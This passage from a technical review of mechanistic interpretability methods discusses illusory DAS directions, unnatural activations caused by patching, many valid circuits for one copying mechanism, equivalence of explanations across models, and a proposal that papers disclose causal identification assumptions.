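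*Whose Effect Is It?* compares the effect of patching one direction with the effect of copying the whole state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the whole effect. The sum is exact in the small network, where "first plus second" raises the output by 2, the third neuron raises it by 2 and "first minus second" lowers it by 2, for a total increase of 2. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

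DAS usually rewards larger effects, which favours such directions. On movie reviews in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that, across fourteen models, training the direction to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated a concept better. But comparing the two effects would not reveal the illusion in the small network, where patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

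### Activations that no input produces

A patch that activates a dormant neuron puts the network into a state it doesn't normally reach. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such unnatural activations with several common methods, including DAS, SAE reconstructions and adding the average difference in activations between two groups.

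Some of these departures from normal activations are harmless. Later layers may ignore the direction in which an activation is unusual, or they may use only the sign of a variable, so an unusual size makes no difference. A departure undermines an explanation if it makes the network reach the expected answer through a computation it never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, each with two natural activations:

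- A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

Three units take these activations as input, and the network answers A if the sum of their outputs is positive. An experimenter tries to change the network's answer from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
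| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The addition changes the answer to A in both cases. In the first case, it does so only by activating unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the experiment had found the difference the network uses to recognise A.

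The same change can have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal and a third class, C. When the signal is 0.8, the active third unit makes the network answer C, although no natural activation would do so at that signal level. Tests with a weaker signal wouldn't reveal this effect, and nobody can test every context.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, the researcher works out which values the variables should have afterwards, finds natural activations with those values and averages them. The penalty keeps the patched activation close to this average along the directions that matter to the algorithm. On simulated data, training on this penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.043 to 0.024, while interchange accuracy hardly changed (98.1% and 97.7%). The penalty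 also improved accuracy on held-out classes.

But an average of natural activations may not be natural. The average of the two A activations above is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of 0, so the network wouldn't recognise it as A. Grant and colleagues also note that their penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. They recommend checking for units that become active only after an intervention.

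### Many circuits for one mechanism

Different circuits can be compatible explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They ran an automated circuit search three times on each of five Pythia models for each of five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control group), producing 75 circuits.

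Much of the difference between the circuits for common and rare words came from the search rather than from separate mechanisms in the model, since repeated searches on the same frequency band also gave different circuits. Connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and activations swapped between bands were interchangeable. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

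The tests could detect separate mechanisms when they existed. In small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The main experiment could still have missed accuracy differences of roughly one to three percentage points, and it didn't look for specialisation within components or at particular positions in the text.

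These results suggest that a network can have far more valid circuits than mechanisms. They don't establish what the shared connections compute. On that question, Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of possible labellings per circuit.

Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid the labelling problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by asking only whether two models share an explanation. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they change parts of each network that don't affect the task and compare the activations of the resulting variants. On a task with known algorithms, the average similarity score was 0.43 among four sorting methods, but 0.01 between the sorting methods and two counting methods.

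On name completion, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, compared with 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one, but they would still have to choose an explanation for the small model.

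### Useful explanations that aren't unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. They interpret part of Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS this way. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

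This reply works well for the network that copies three numbers and adds them. "Add the first two, then the third" and "add the last two, then the first" are both correct about the swaps they describe, so a researcher can use whichever is convenient.

An explanation is less reliable when someone uses it to choose a new kind of intervention. In the network with the dormant neuron, patching "first plus second" controls the output perfectly. Someone who concluded that those two neurons carry the value might delete the third as unnecessary, which would make the output 0 for every input. Researchers therefore need to test an explanation on the kinds of intervention and input for which they plan to use it.

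### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that papers say what their causal conclusions depend on. They ask researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
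4. Test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a parallel one, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. Researchers can already test some of these. For instance, removing the disconnected part of a patched direction helps reveal a dormant pathway.

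Lin and Liu looked for such disclosures in ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. In a second audit of 30 papers, Lin and Liu again found no dedicated sections, and they found this use of scores in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two people who coded them.

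The audits are weak evidence about how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In the larger audit, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a particular section, so finding zero out of 30 adds little to the smaller audit's zero out of ten. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

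Lin and Liu say their case rests on the logic of causal claims, not on these counts. They acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and for findings that would count against them.
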